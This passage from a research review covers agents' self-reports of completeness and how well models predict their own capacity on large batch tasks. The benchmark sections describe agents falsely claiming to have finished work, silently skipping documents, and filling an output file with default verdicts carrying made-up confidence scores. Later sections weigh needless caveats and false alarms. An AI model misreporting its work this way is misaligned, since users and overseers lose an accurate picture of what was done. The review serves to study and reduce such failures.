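The rates probably do not carry over to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues built the tasks to require thorough reading, since simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. A planning brief may not require opening all 519 documents, which might excuse the omissions but not a false claim to have opened them. Smyth and colleagues also cite some evidence from real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misalignment it identified, not of the sessions.

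### Searches of very large collections

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested agents on document collections that mostly do not fit in a context window. Each of the ten tasks asks for every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper reporting a particular drug reaction, or every court passage that wrongly summarizes a case it cites. The collections range from about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which roughly 4% to 8% qualify. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra worked in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code. Each agent ran each task ten times, each time on a random half of the collection.

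On average, GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of the qualifying documents, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Opus 5.5 82%. When given just 100 documents, half of which qualified, each agent found about 93% of the qualifying documents, so judging them was not the main difficulty. In the large collections, the two Codex agents mostly wrote programs that filtered documents by simple rules, and read only a sample. Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among subagents running a smaller model.

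The researchers then checked the final message of each run for any sign that the results might be incomplete.

| Agent (100 runs each) | Acknowledged that results might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of its method | Gave no hint of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the agent gave no hint that documents might be missing. A warning that some were missing would have been accurate every time, because even the best of those runs found less than 99% of the qualifying documents.

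This silence matters more on some tasks than on others. When asked to find medical errors in clinical notes, both Codex agents saw most of the text and found about 95% of the errors. They did much worse on the court passages, where GPT-6.1-Sol found 24% of the qualifying passages on average and GPT-6-Astra found 34%. In a typical run, they saw most of the text of only about 3% of the passages. None of those 20 runs ended with an acknowledgement that the agent had fallen short. Sixteen other Codex runs did, 14 of them on the largest collection.

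Some acknowledgements were precise, such as one that gave the number of records the agent had individually reviewed (6,150 of 145,478). Others were less informative. In a separate run on that entire collection, GPT-6.1-Sol described its classifications as "partly unverified" when it had seen text from 0.57% of the documents.

These agents had less reason to mention gaps than the agents in OverclaimBench did. The published instructions required the agent to find every matching record and write a list of identifiers to a file, but not to report how much it had read. These may not be the full instructions, because one log from GPT-6-Astra mentions a second required file, with an entry for every claim in the collection, that does not appear in the published prompts. In that run the agent had recorded verdicts on 2,467 of 25,252 claims. Its program filled in default verdicts for most of the others,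 including some the model had never seen, with confidence values between 0.72 and 0.9 based on how many of a claim's words appeared in the evidence. If a user received this file, it would have made the review look more thorough than it was.

No current model could read most of these collections in one go, but that only partly explains why the agents fell short. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that passed every document to a cheap model, GPT-6-Luna, up to twenty at a time. It found 81% of the qualifying documents, though with more false matches, and cost about $29 for one pass through the ten tasks. The same pass cost about $36 with GPT-6.1-Sol and $173 with GPT-6-Astra. The new text those two models took in and wrote equalled only 6% to 8% of the collections, and they could have arranged to cover far more. To report truthfully, an agent would have to say both that the collection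 was too large to read at once and that it had chosen to filter and sample the documents.

### Unfinished cases reported as complete

File reviews and searches have a fixed list of items, but in much other work the agent has to find out what needs doing. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. To get someone a new walker, for example, the agent must find out which insurer pays, obtain a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, with up to 150 actions per attempt. An agent that thinks it is done ends the case with a written summary.

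Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 71% of the unfinished runs, the agent ended the case itself, and only 219 runs reached the action limit. Reviewers who did not know the model or the result classified 717 summaries as clearly claiming completion, and 233 of those (32%) came from unfinished runs.

This 32% is not comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench because it is a share of completion claims, not of unfinished runs. About 22% of the unfinished runs ended with a clear but false claim of completion, compared with 53% in OverclaimBench. The 22% may be too low because the researchers did not count summaries that mixed finished and open work (34% of all summaries), some of which may also have obscured a gap. The classification is also somewhat uncertain, since the first two reviewers agreed only moderately and others had to settle their disagreements.

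Many of these false claims could be honest mistakes. The agents never saw the list of required outcomes, so an agent that failed to discover a necessary form might sincerely report the case as closed. When the researchers gave two of the models a workable sequence of steps, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. Evidently these models could do the work but often did not know what it required. An agent in OverclaimBench, by contrast, could list the files and compare the list with what it had opened.

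A true claim of completion can also leave out something important. In 254 of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without required permission, such as the patient's consent.

### How much the differences between models mean

Claude Opus models do best in all three studies of agents. In BABA-Bench, 88% of Claude Opus 5's completion claims were correct, the highest rate of any model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest at 30%. But this comparison mostly reflects ability, because a model that claimed completion after every run would be right as often as it finished. Opus 5 finished 82% of its runs, so its claims were only slightly more reliable than if it had claimed completion every time. Haiku 4.5 finished 14%, so its claims were about twice as reliable as they would have been under the same rule, though most were still false.

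The contrast in MExAS is harder to attribute because the extra candour could come from either the model or the software. Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models ran in different software, with different built-in instructions and ways of dividing up work. OverclaimBench provides a partial check. Seven of its models ran in Claude Code, and between 59% and 85% of their incomplete runs were misleading, so the software alone does not determine how often a model misleads. The three GPT-5.6 models ran only in Codex, so it is unclear how much of their 90% to 96% rate is due to Codex.

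The six-point difference between Claude Opus 5 (59%) and GLM-5.3 (65%) could easily be due to chance, since Claude's figure is based on 61 incomplete runs. GPT-5.6-luna differs from both by too much for chance to be a likely explanation. Some of that difference may still depend on which tasks each model left incomplete, because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof task than in the others.

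More capable models do not seem to report their failures more honestly. Smyth and colleagues found no such trend among incomplete runs within either the Claude or the GPT family. The setting can make a large difference. Vasudevan and colleagues cite *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), in which false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures on customer-service tasks where only the agent could act, but 3% of failures on tasks where the user could act too.

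In MExAS, Opus 5.5 mentioned possible gaps or a limitation of its method in 99 of 100 runs. Nearly all of those runs had missed something, so the caveats were mostly warranted. But when almost every search comes with a caveat, the user can't tell a search that found 97% of the documents from one that found 34%, unless the caveat includes numbers. Researchers would need a mixture of complete and incomplete runs to find out whether Opus 5.5 can tell them apart.

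When a less forthcoming model's report mentions no gap, the model may still have skipped files. In OverclaimBench, 988 of the 1,140 reports contained no admission, and the agent had touched every file in only 37% of those runs. The highest share for any model was 54%, for Claude Fable 5.

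## Can a model tell that a task is too large for it?

A model can tell to some extent. When researchers ask for a probability of success, most models give somewhat higher estimates for tasks they later complete than for tasks they later fail. But the estimates are often badly wrong, and the little evidence about item counts suggests that most models don't correctly predict how much their accuracy falls as the number of items rises.

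### What a model can notice, and when

Before it starts on 500 film reviews, a model can estimate their number, length and apparent difficulty, but it can't identify which ones it will get wrong. The item count is probably the most useful clue, but only if the model has information about how its accuracy changes with batch size, which the request doesn't provide.

Partway through the batch, the model has some experience of it. It may have found that every tenth review is sarcastic, noticed a mistake in an earlier label, or used half its permitted output on the first hundred reviews. If it has begun to skip reviews, its written reasoning will often show this.

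After finishing, a model can compare its output with the input. If it was given 500 reviews and returned 430 labels, a count will show that 70 are missing. To find wrong labels, the model must classify some of the reviews again, and it may repeat its mistakes.

It is much easier for a model to report truthfully that it stopped early than that its accuracy was poor. It still has to compare the work it did with the work requested and report the result, and in OverclaimBench most agents that left files untouched did not.

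### Predictions before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on GPT, Claude and Llama models. In the simplest, they showed each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks, one at a time, and asked how likely it was to solve each in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in separate sessions.

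Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family, where more capable models made it more accurately and were less overconfident. Most Claude models still made it less accurately than several of the GPT and Llama models.

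The researchers had to switch reasoning off for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then judged the finished solution instead of making a prediction. With reasoning off, the results are weaker evidence about models as people now use them.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to predict other things about their own answers. Guessing would give 50% on each test:

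- **Associations:** The model had to say which words it would list as related to a given word. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.
- **Refusals:** The model had to say whether it would answer a request or decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly in one direction, predicting that they would decline and then answering.
- **Difficulty:** The model had to rank four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, among questions with the same result, if it wrote a longer answer. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts (68.3% against 68.7%).

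Ranking questions by difficulty is the closest of these to judging a batch, and the larger models are moderately good at it. This may not require much self-knowledge, though, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared 20 models on six benchmarks and found that, on knowledge questions, the models' confidence mostly reflected a shared estimate of which questions were hard. It did not predict where one model would do better or worse than the others.

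A shared sense of difficulty could support a general warning that long lists are risky. But a model could not use it to judge whether 200 reviews are too many for that particular model, and the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments differed enormously in how much they could handle.

### Why sensible choices earned too little

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it did not, and declining cost nothing. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. All the models had solved half of the tasks and failed the other half, with small adjustments for two newer models. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

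A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would earn nothing on average. One with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

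If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit on a contract is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. Suppose a model estimates 90% for every task it can solve and 70% for every task it can't. Its discrimination is perfect, but the 70% estimates are too high. They imply an expected profit of 40 cents on each impossible task, so the model follows the rule, accepts them all, and loses a dollar each time. Over an equal mix of solvable and impossible tasks, it earns nothing.

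The same model could earn the maximum by accepting only contracts it estimates have more than an 80% chance of success, without getting better at telling tasks apart. Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. It turned down many more contracts, though its AUROC did not rise and its estimates fell only a little.

Barkan and colleagues checked that the models really were following their own estimates. For each level of past profit *w*, they looked for a threshold probability that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and found that such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold *p*\*, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining:

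*p*\* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*\*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *u* is the value the contractor places on having a given amount of money. If every dollar is worth the same, *p*\* is 50%. If losing a dollar matters more than gaining one, *p*\* is higher. All the models were cautious in this sense, which partly made up for their overconfidence. The remaining overconfidence mostly led to forgone profit, as with GPT 4.1, rather than ruin.

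A model that accepts 500 reviews because it expects to classify them well is in much the same position as the contractor. Accepting is reasonable given its estimate, but the estimate is too high. Unlike the contractor, the model rarely learns that it failed, because a user who receives a total of 312 usually doesn't know that the correct total is 297. Even with feedback, the contractors remained overconfident. After repeated failures, and with a prompt that told them to treat such failures as evidence of overconfidence, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

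The contracts were probably also easier to judge than a batch near the limit of a model's capacity, because tasks that every model solves or every model fails are unusually clear-cut.

### Confidence during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's estimates to improve once it had begun a task. In their third experiment, ten GPT and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps. After every action, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. The researchers told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on the fixes.

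Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submission than after the first action. The Sonnet models got better at this early on and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, until the two groups were hard to tell apart. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

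Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on later models and harder software problems. An agent attempted each of 100 tasks, and separate agents running the same model estimated its chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished changes to the program. In one version of the final check, the estimating agents were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the AUROC of each set of estimates.

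| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All of these are poor. All three models did slightly better before the work than after it, but with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent that checks it. After the attempt, the estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (true success rate 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%).

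Claude's average confidence fell during the work, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop did not help identify which attempts would fail. Confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks Claude solved and by 38 on those it failed. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have cut off about the same share of the attempts that were going to succeed as of those that were going to fail.

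Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally for working and broken programs, by 11 and 12 points, so the estimates were no better at distinguishing the two. The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken programs, as they should, but the difference was not statistically significant. It seems worth trying the same approach on a batch, by asking a model to find missing or doubtful items instead of asking whether it has finished.

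Models may do better on batches, because each item usually has its own right answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should track the chance that the whole task succeeds, because in long tasks many different actions may be acceptable and no one can say whether a single step was correct. In a batch of reviews, a model can mark doubtful items as it goes and use their number to estimate how many more to expect. If it was unsure of 20 of the first 250 reviews in a batch of 500, it should expect about 20 more, assuming the second half is no harder and its accuracy holds up. The second assumption is doubtful in a large batch. An early estimate may also be of little use. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents doing long research tasks, concludes that uncertainty early in the work cannot predict failure.

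### Estimating how much is missing

A different question is whether agents can tell how much of a job they have done. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' estimates of completeness with the actual figures. In each task, the agent sees only the abstract of a Wikipedia article or a survey of machine learning research and searches for the hidden passages. To test the estimates fairly, the researchers gave six models identical partial collections of passages and asked what fraction of the whole had been found.

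They scored the estimates by *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average. Four of the six models scored below zero. The best, GPT-oss-120b, scored 0.43 on Wikipedia and 0.45 on the surveys. All six tended to guess too high when almost nothing had been found, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported that a collection was nearly complete when it contained very little.

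The researchers then used held-out examples to find how wide a margin around each model's estimates would contain the true value 90% of the time. On Wikipedia, it was 38 percentage points either way for GPT-oss-120b and 74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the 38-point margin, an estimate that half the material has been found gives a range of 12% to 88%.

These models were mostly small or old, and they weren't told the total number of items. An agent given a batch knows the total, so with a list of 240 proofs it doesn't have to estimate what fraction it has opened. The SeekerGym results matter more for open-ended searches like those in *MExAS*, where the agent doesn't know how many documents qualify. In those searches, it would do better to report how many documents it has read than to guess how many it has missed.

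### Signals inside the model

Besides a model's stated confidence, researchers can look for evidence of what it can detect in its activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers, before the model starts its answer, whether that answer will be right.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on trivia questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it. They then tested this probe on other kinds of question and compared it with the model's stated confidence. The table gives the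 range of AUROC across the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medal winners | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On factual questions, the models' activations contained much more information about upcoming errors than their stated confidence did. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on trivia predicted errors no better than chance, while a probe of its activations scored 0.80. The probe failed on the school mathematics problems, which take several steps.

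In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) got better results on mathematics by training probes directly on mathematics problems. But their probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more. When they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort. On programming tasks the probes reached up to 0.91, but a classifier that used only the words of the question did nearly as well, and slightly better for one model.

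Neither study tested batches. The loss of accuracy at higher reasoning effort is a bad sign, because many batch failures seem to arise during the work, as when a model reads the first 200 items and extrapolates. Activations recorded before the work began might not reveal such failures. Researchers would also have to show that a batch probe predicts failure better than a simple item count, because a probe that had learned only to recognise long lists would still score well on a mixture of small and large batches.

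A model's activations can reveal information that its answers leave out. Researchers detect this information with an external probe, which they train on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when generating text. The model's wording depends on what its training rewarded, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists two suspected causes of overconfident wording: training on human ratings, and training data in which failure and uncertainty rarely appear.

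The signal can sometimes affect what a model says or does. Some of the models tested by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues occasionally answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and those questions had very low probe scores, lower than most of the questions the models got wrong. So these models seem to admit ignorance only when the internal signal is extreme. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3 models either answer a question directly or search for help. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong. But *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that, although accuracy generally rose with stated confidence, models did not consistently reason longer when their confidence was low.

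Models may state the problem and carry on anyway. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) gave models questions with several conditions, such as naming three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world. Models often acknowledged that an answer might not meet all the conditions but gave it anyway, especially if it was a famous name. When the researchers asked for a comparison of three articles but left one out, some models said they were treating the missing article as hypothetical, then invented it. The researchers did not count how often this happened, and the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Such an acknowledgement is a flag, since the user can read it, but not a very good one when the wrong answer follows.

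### Do models know how accuracy changes with item count?

No published study appears to have asked language models to predict their accuracy on text batches of different sizes. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, come closest. They tested 33 models that can process images on tasks that included counting the objects in a picture. Before the test, each model saw three example questions from one range of object counts, such as 1 to 3 or 21 to 50, and predicted how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly.

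All 27 open-weight models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall as the number of objects rose. Of these, 22 predicted that their accuracy with 21 to 50 objects would be within five percentage points of their accuracy with 1 to 3. For nearly every model, the average fall among the other models was a better estimate of its actual fall than its own prediction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were exceptions because they remained much more accurate than other models on crowded pictures.

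A model may misjudge crowded images for reasons that don't apply to text, such as a list of reviews. Models can at least respond to a number in a task description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) presents a system that forecasts test scores from a description of the test. The system's forecasts fell by an average of 15.6 points as the number of answer options rose from 2 to 20, but the researchers did not check whether real scores fell by a similar amount.

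The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could take film reviews with known labels and make 50 random batches at each of several sizes between 10 and 2,000. In one session, the model would receive a description of the task, three sample reviews and the item count, then predict what share of the labels it would get right and its chance of returning a complete list. In a second session, it would make the same predictions after seeing the full batch. It would then label the batch in a fresh session, giving new estimates halfway through and at the end. The first session is important for reasoning models, which might start labelling reviews while thinking about their prediction if they could see the full batch. Researchers would need to score missing labels and wrong labels separately.

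AUROC alone would be misleading here. Suppose a model predicts a 95% chance of success for 10 reviews and 91% for 2,000, when the true figures are 99% and 10%. Its AUROC would be high because it ranked the sizes correctly. But if the user requires a 90% chance of success, the model would accept both sizes without warning. It is more useful to compare predicted and actual capacity at a stated standard. Researchers should also calculate AUROC among batches of the same size, to test whether the model's predictions reflect anything beyond the count, and compare those predictions with the average results of other models.

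### Could a model learn its capacity as a fact?

A model doesn't have to detect its limits itself if someone has measured them. If GPT-5 had warned about every request for an exact total across more than 500 items, Chen and colleagues' results imply that more than 70% of its warnings would have been justified, and fewer than 10% of the batches it accepted without a warning would have failed, assuming equal numbers of batches of each size they tested. Nothing in the studies of stated confidence suggests that GPT-5 could have done as well by introspection.

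But GPT-5 could not have learned that rule from its training data, because nobody can measure a model before it exists. Training data describes earlier models, so a newer model that relied on the GPT-5 figure might warn users about batches it could handle easily.

In 2025, Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but overconfidence is no longer universal. In Kim and Moon's tests of 11 kinds of visual task, 23 of 26 open-weight models overestimated their accuracy, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated theirs by 12 and 18 percentage points. One possible explanation is that their training data included many accounts of weaker models' failures. A strong model might now warn that a task is too large when it could do it reliably.

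There is also a theoretical objection to storing limits as facts, but it matters little for batches. A table of capacities for a few dozen common tasks would fit on a page, and it would be useful even if incomplete. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) argues informally that no system can contain a complete description of what it doesn't know. If a system has *n* bits of capacity and uses *m* of them for knowledge, the description has to fit into the other *n* − *m* bits and yet cover all *n*, including itself.

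A model's capacity figure for one task may not apply to another. Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of visual task. The models had learned their general level of accuracy, but when asked, in effect, which of two kinds was harder for them, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Using the average accuracy of other models to choose gave the right answer at least 94% of the time. A model that had learned how many film reviews it could handle reliably might therefore have little idea how many contracts it could handle.

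Developers could instead measure each release and put the results in the instructions that accompany every request. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether such information helps models predict how often they will behave in various ways. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when models had only a general description of the situation, and rose to 0.19 when they had a record of their own measured behaviour. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records and asked to predict the other models' behaviour, reached 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

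If the benefit comes from the measurements, the model doing the work does not have to apply them. A developer could keep the capacity figures in the surrounding software, update them with each release, and have a program count the items and trigger the warning.

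## When is a warning worth its cost, and what should it say?

A warning is worth giving when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the trouble it causes. A one-line warning takes seconds to read, while a silent failure can spoil the whole result, so a warning is often worth giving even when failure is fairly unlikely. Warnings are not worth giving if they come so often, or contain so little information, that people ignore them.

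### What users can't see for themselves

A user given only a total can't tell whether it is right, and the lack of a caveat may mislead them. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people interpret statements without hedges as confident and may therefore overestimate how reliable they are.

Testing the model first doesn't necessarily help. A careful user might try ten reviews, check the answer, and then try fifty. Both trials could easily go well, since performance in Chen and colleagues' experiments clearly declined only with larger batches. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, distinguishes learned trust from trust that comes from a person's disposition or situation. This user has good reason for their learned trust, but it is based on much smaller batches than the one they need the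 model to process.

Checking all 500 labels afterwards, at 15 seconds each, would take about two hours and defeat the purpose of delegating. Spot checks are quicker but miss a lot. If 25 of the 500 labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains none of the errors about 35% of the time, and the user would have to check 56 labels for a 95% chance of finding even one. If the model gave only a total, the user has no labels to sample. A good warning identifies the results that are worth the time to check.

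### Objections to warning

False alarms lead people to ignore warnings, and developers already treat needless caveats as a defect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" among the improvements in a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, and attribute the changes to user feedback. These are good reasons not to attach a caveat to every long answer. They are weaker reasons to avoid a warning that appears mainly on batches that would go wrong, although few current models could be that selective.

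Warnings can also stall unattended work. If an agent stops at one in the morning to ask whether it may process 400 files in smaller groups, the files will still be unprocessed when its user wakes up. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) studied a related problem by removing information from long tasks and letting agents question a simulated user. They ran agents on each of 285 altered tasks to check whether the missing information mattered. GPT-5.2 asked often and gained a lot overall but little per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked selectively and gained more per question. When the simulated user was a busy executive instead of an available supervisor, agents asked less and accepted a higher risk of failure. Models that seldom asked needless questions were also more likely to proceed on wrong assumptions.

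But an agent can flag a problem without stopping. Only the user can supply a missing instruction, but an agent with too many files can start on some of them and put the warning in its report. Anthropic gives similar advice in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. On long autonomous tasks, it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for human input, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. An agent should still stop before doing something it can't undo, such as deleting 400 files it has judged to be duplicates.

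A third worry is that warnings will excuse low effort. In OverclaimBench, agents skipped files even in a small security audit. If users accepted "this batch is too large" as an explanation, the agents could skip the same files and sound honest. A warning should therefore include something the user can check, such as a list of the items the model finished. The user can also tell the model to go ahead. If it then handles the batch well, the warning was a false alarm, and the developer should fix a model that keeps giving false alarms.

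The hardest objection to answer is that a model that misjudges itself will warn at the wrong times. Most models researchers have tested are overconfident, so they would often stay silent when a warning was most needed. Even a measured capacity can go out of date without anyone noticing. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It also reduced thinking time for the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Reasoning seems to help a lot on large batches, so a capacity figure measured in December may have been too high for those weeks.

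This objection applies mainly to predictions, since even a model with poor self-knowledge can find missing labels by counting. For predictions, much depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A rule for when to warn

Let *q* be the chance that the model will fail to meet the user's standard on a batch. A silent failure costs *s*, and a warning costs *w*, which covers the time to read it and any delay or extra work it causes. Assume for now that a warning always prevents the loss. Staying silent then has an expected cost of *qs*, and warning costs *w* whether or not the model would have failed. Warning is cheaper when

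*q* > *w*/*s*.

If a silent failure is 20 times as bad as a warning, the model should warn whenever its chance of failure is above 1/20, or 5%.

The model has to apply this rule to its own estimate, which may be wrong. The table shows the consequences at these prices.

| Model's estimate of success | True chance of success | What the model does | Expected cost | Expected cost with a correct estimate |
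|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Stays silent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 97% | 60% | Stays silent | 8 | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | Warns | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 99% | Warns | 1 | 0.2 |

If a model estimates a 97% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, it follows the rule and gives no warning, so the expected loss is 8 instead of 1. Warning about a batch with a 99% chance of success wastes only 0.8. A needless warning wastes at most 1 here, while a missing one can waste up to 19, so a model that is unsure of its estimate should lean towards warning.

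A developer who knows that a model is overconfident can have it warn more readily, for example whenever it estimates less than a 99% chance of success. As with Barkan and colleagues' programming contracts, this works only if the model's estimates are higher for requests it is likely to complete than for those it is likely to fail.

The cost of a warning depends on how it is given. A sentence at the end of a report might cost 0.1, which lowers the threshold to a 0.5% chance of failure. Halting an overnight job might cost 10, which raises it to 50%. An agent that sees a 30% chance of failure should therefore keep working and mention the risk in its report.

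The harm from failure varies even more. For someone curious about a film, a wrong total might be only twice as bad as a warning, so the model should warn when failure is more likely than success. For a lawyer looking for a dangerous clause in 500 contracts, a failure might be a thousand times as bad as a warning, so the model should warn when the chance of failure is above 0.1%. Hardly any batch of that size is so safe, so the lawyer would get a warning almost every time and learn almost nothing from it. An estimate of how many clauses the model is likely to miss, or a list of the contracts it found hard to read, would be more useful.

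A model usually doesn't know the stakes, but it can guess them from the task. They are probably higher for contracts than for film reviews. If the user is present, the model can also ask how many errors would be acceptable. The answer would also define what counts as failure.

### Do people act on warnings?

The rule assumes that every warning prevents the loss. If users act on only a fraction *h* of warnings, the expected cost of warning rises to *w* + (1 − *h*)*qs*, and the condition becomes

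*q* > *w*/(*hs*).

At the same prices, if users act on half of the warnings, the threshold doubles to 10%.

Experiments show that a model's statements about its uncertainty can change what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

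*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, so a mild hedge might make a wrong total more believable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. This may reduce overreliance, but it takes users more effort, so it would suit the lawyer better than the film fan.

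None of these findings comes from a test of warnings about batches, which are harder to check. Someone who doubts a single medical answer can look it up, but someone who doubts 500 labels has to spend two hours checking them or send the batch again. Records of real conversations can't replace such a test because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they mostly don't show what users believe or later decide.

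False alarms probably reduce *h*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students do a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. This is a problem for the simple rule, because a model that warned only about batches with a failure risk just above 5% would give about 19 false alarms for every justified warning.

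Suppose users treat batch warnings the way those students treated alarms. Of 100 batches, 10 would fail. One model never warns, another always warns, and a selective model warns about 12 batches, including 9 of the 10 that would fail. The prices are again 1 and 20.

| Policy | Warnings | Justified warnings | Total cost if users act on every warning | Total cost if users act on the same share as are justified |
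|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Always warn | 100 | 10 | 100 | 280 |
| Warn selectively | 12 | 9 | 32 | 77 |

If users act on every warning, always warning costs half as much as silence. If they act on only a tenth of the warnings, it costs 280, which is more than silence. That figure is probably too high, since people spend less time on warnings they ignore, but even if ignored warnings cost nothing, the total would be 190, only slightly less than the cost of silence. The selective model costs much less than silence whether users act on every warning or only a tenth of them.

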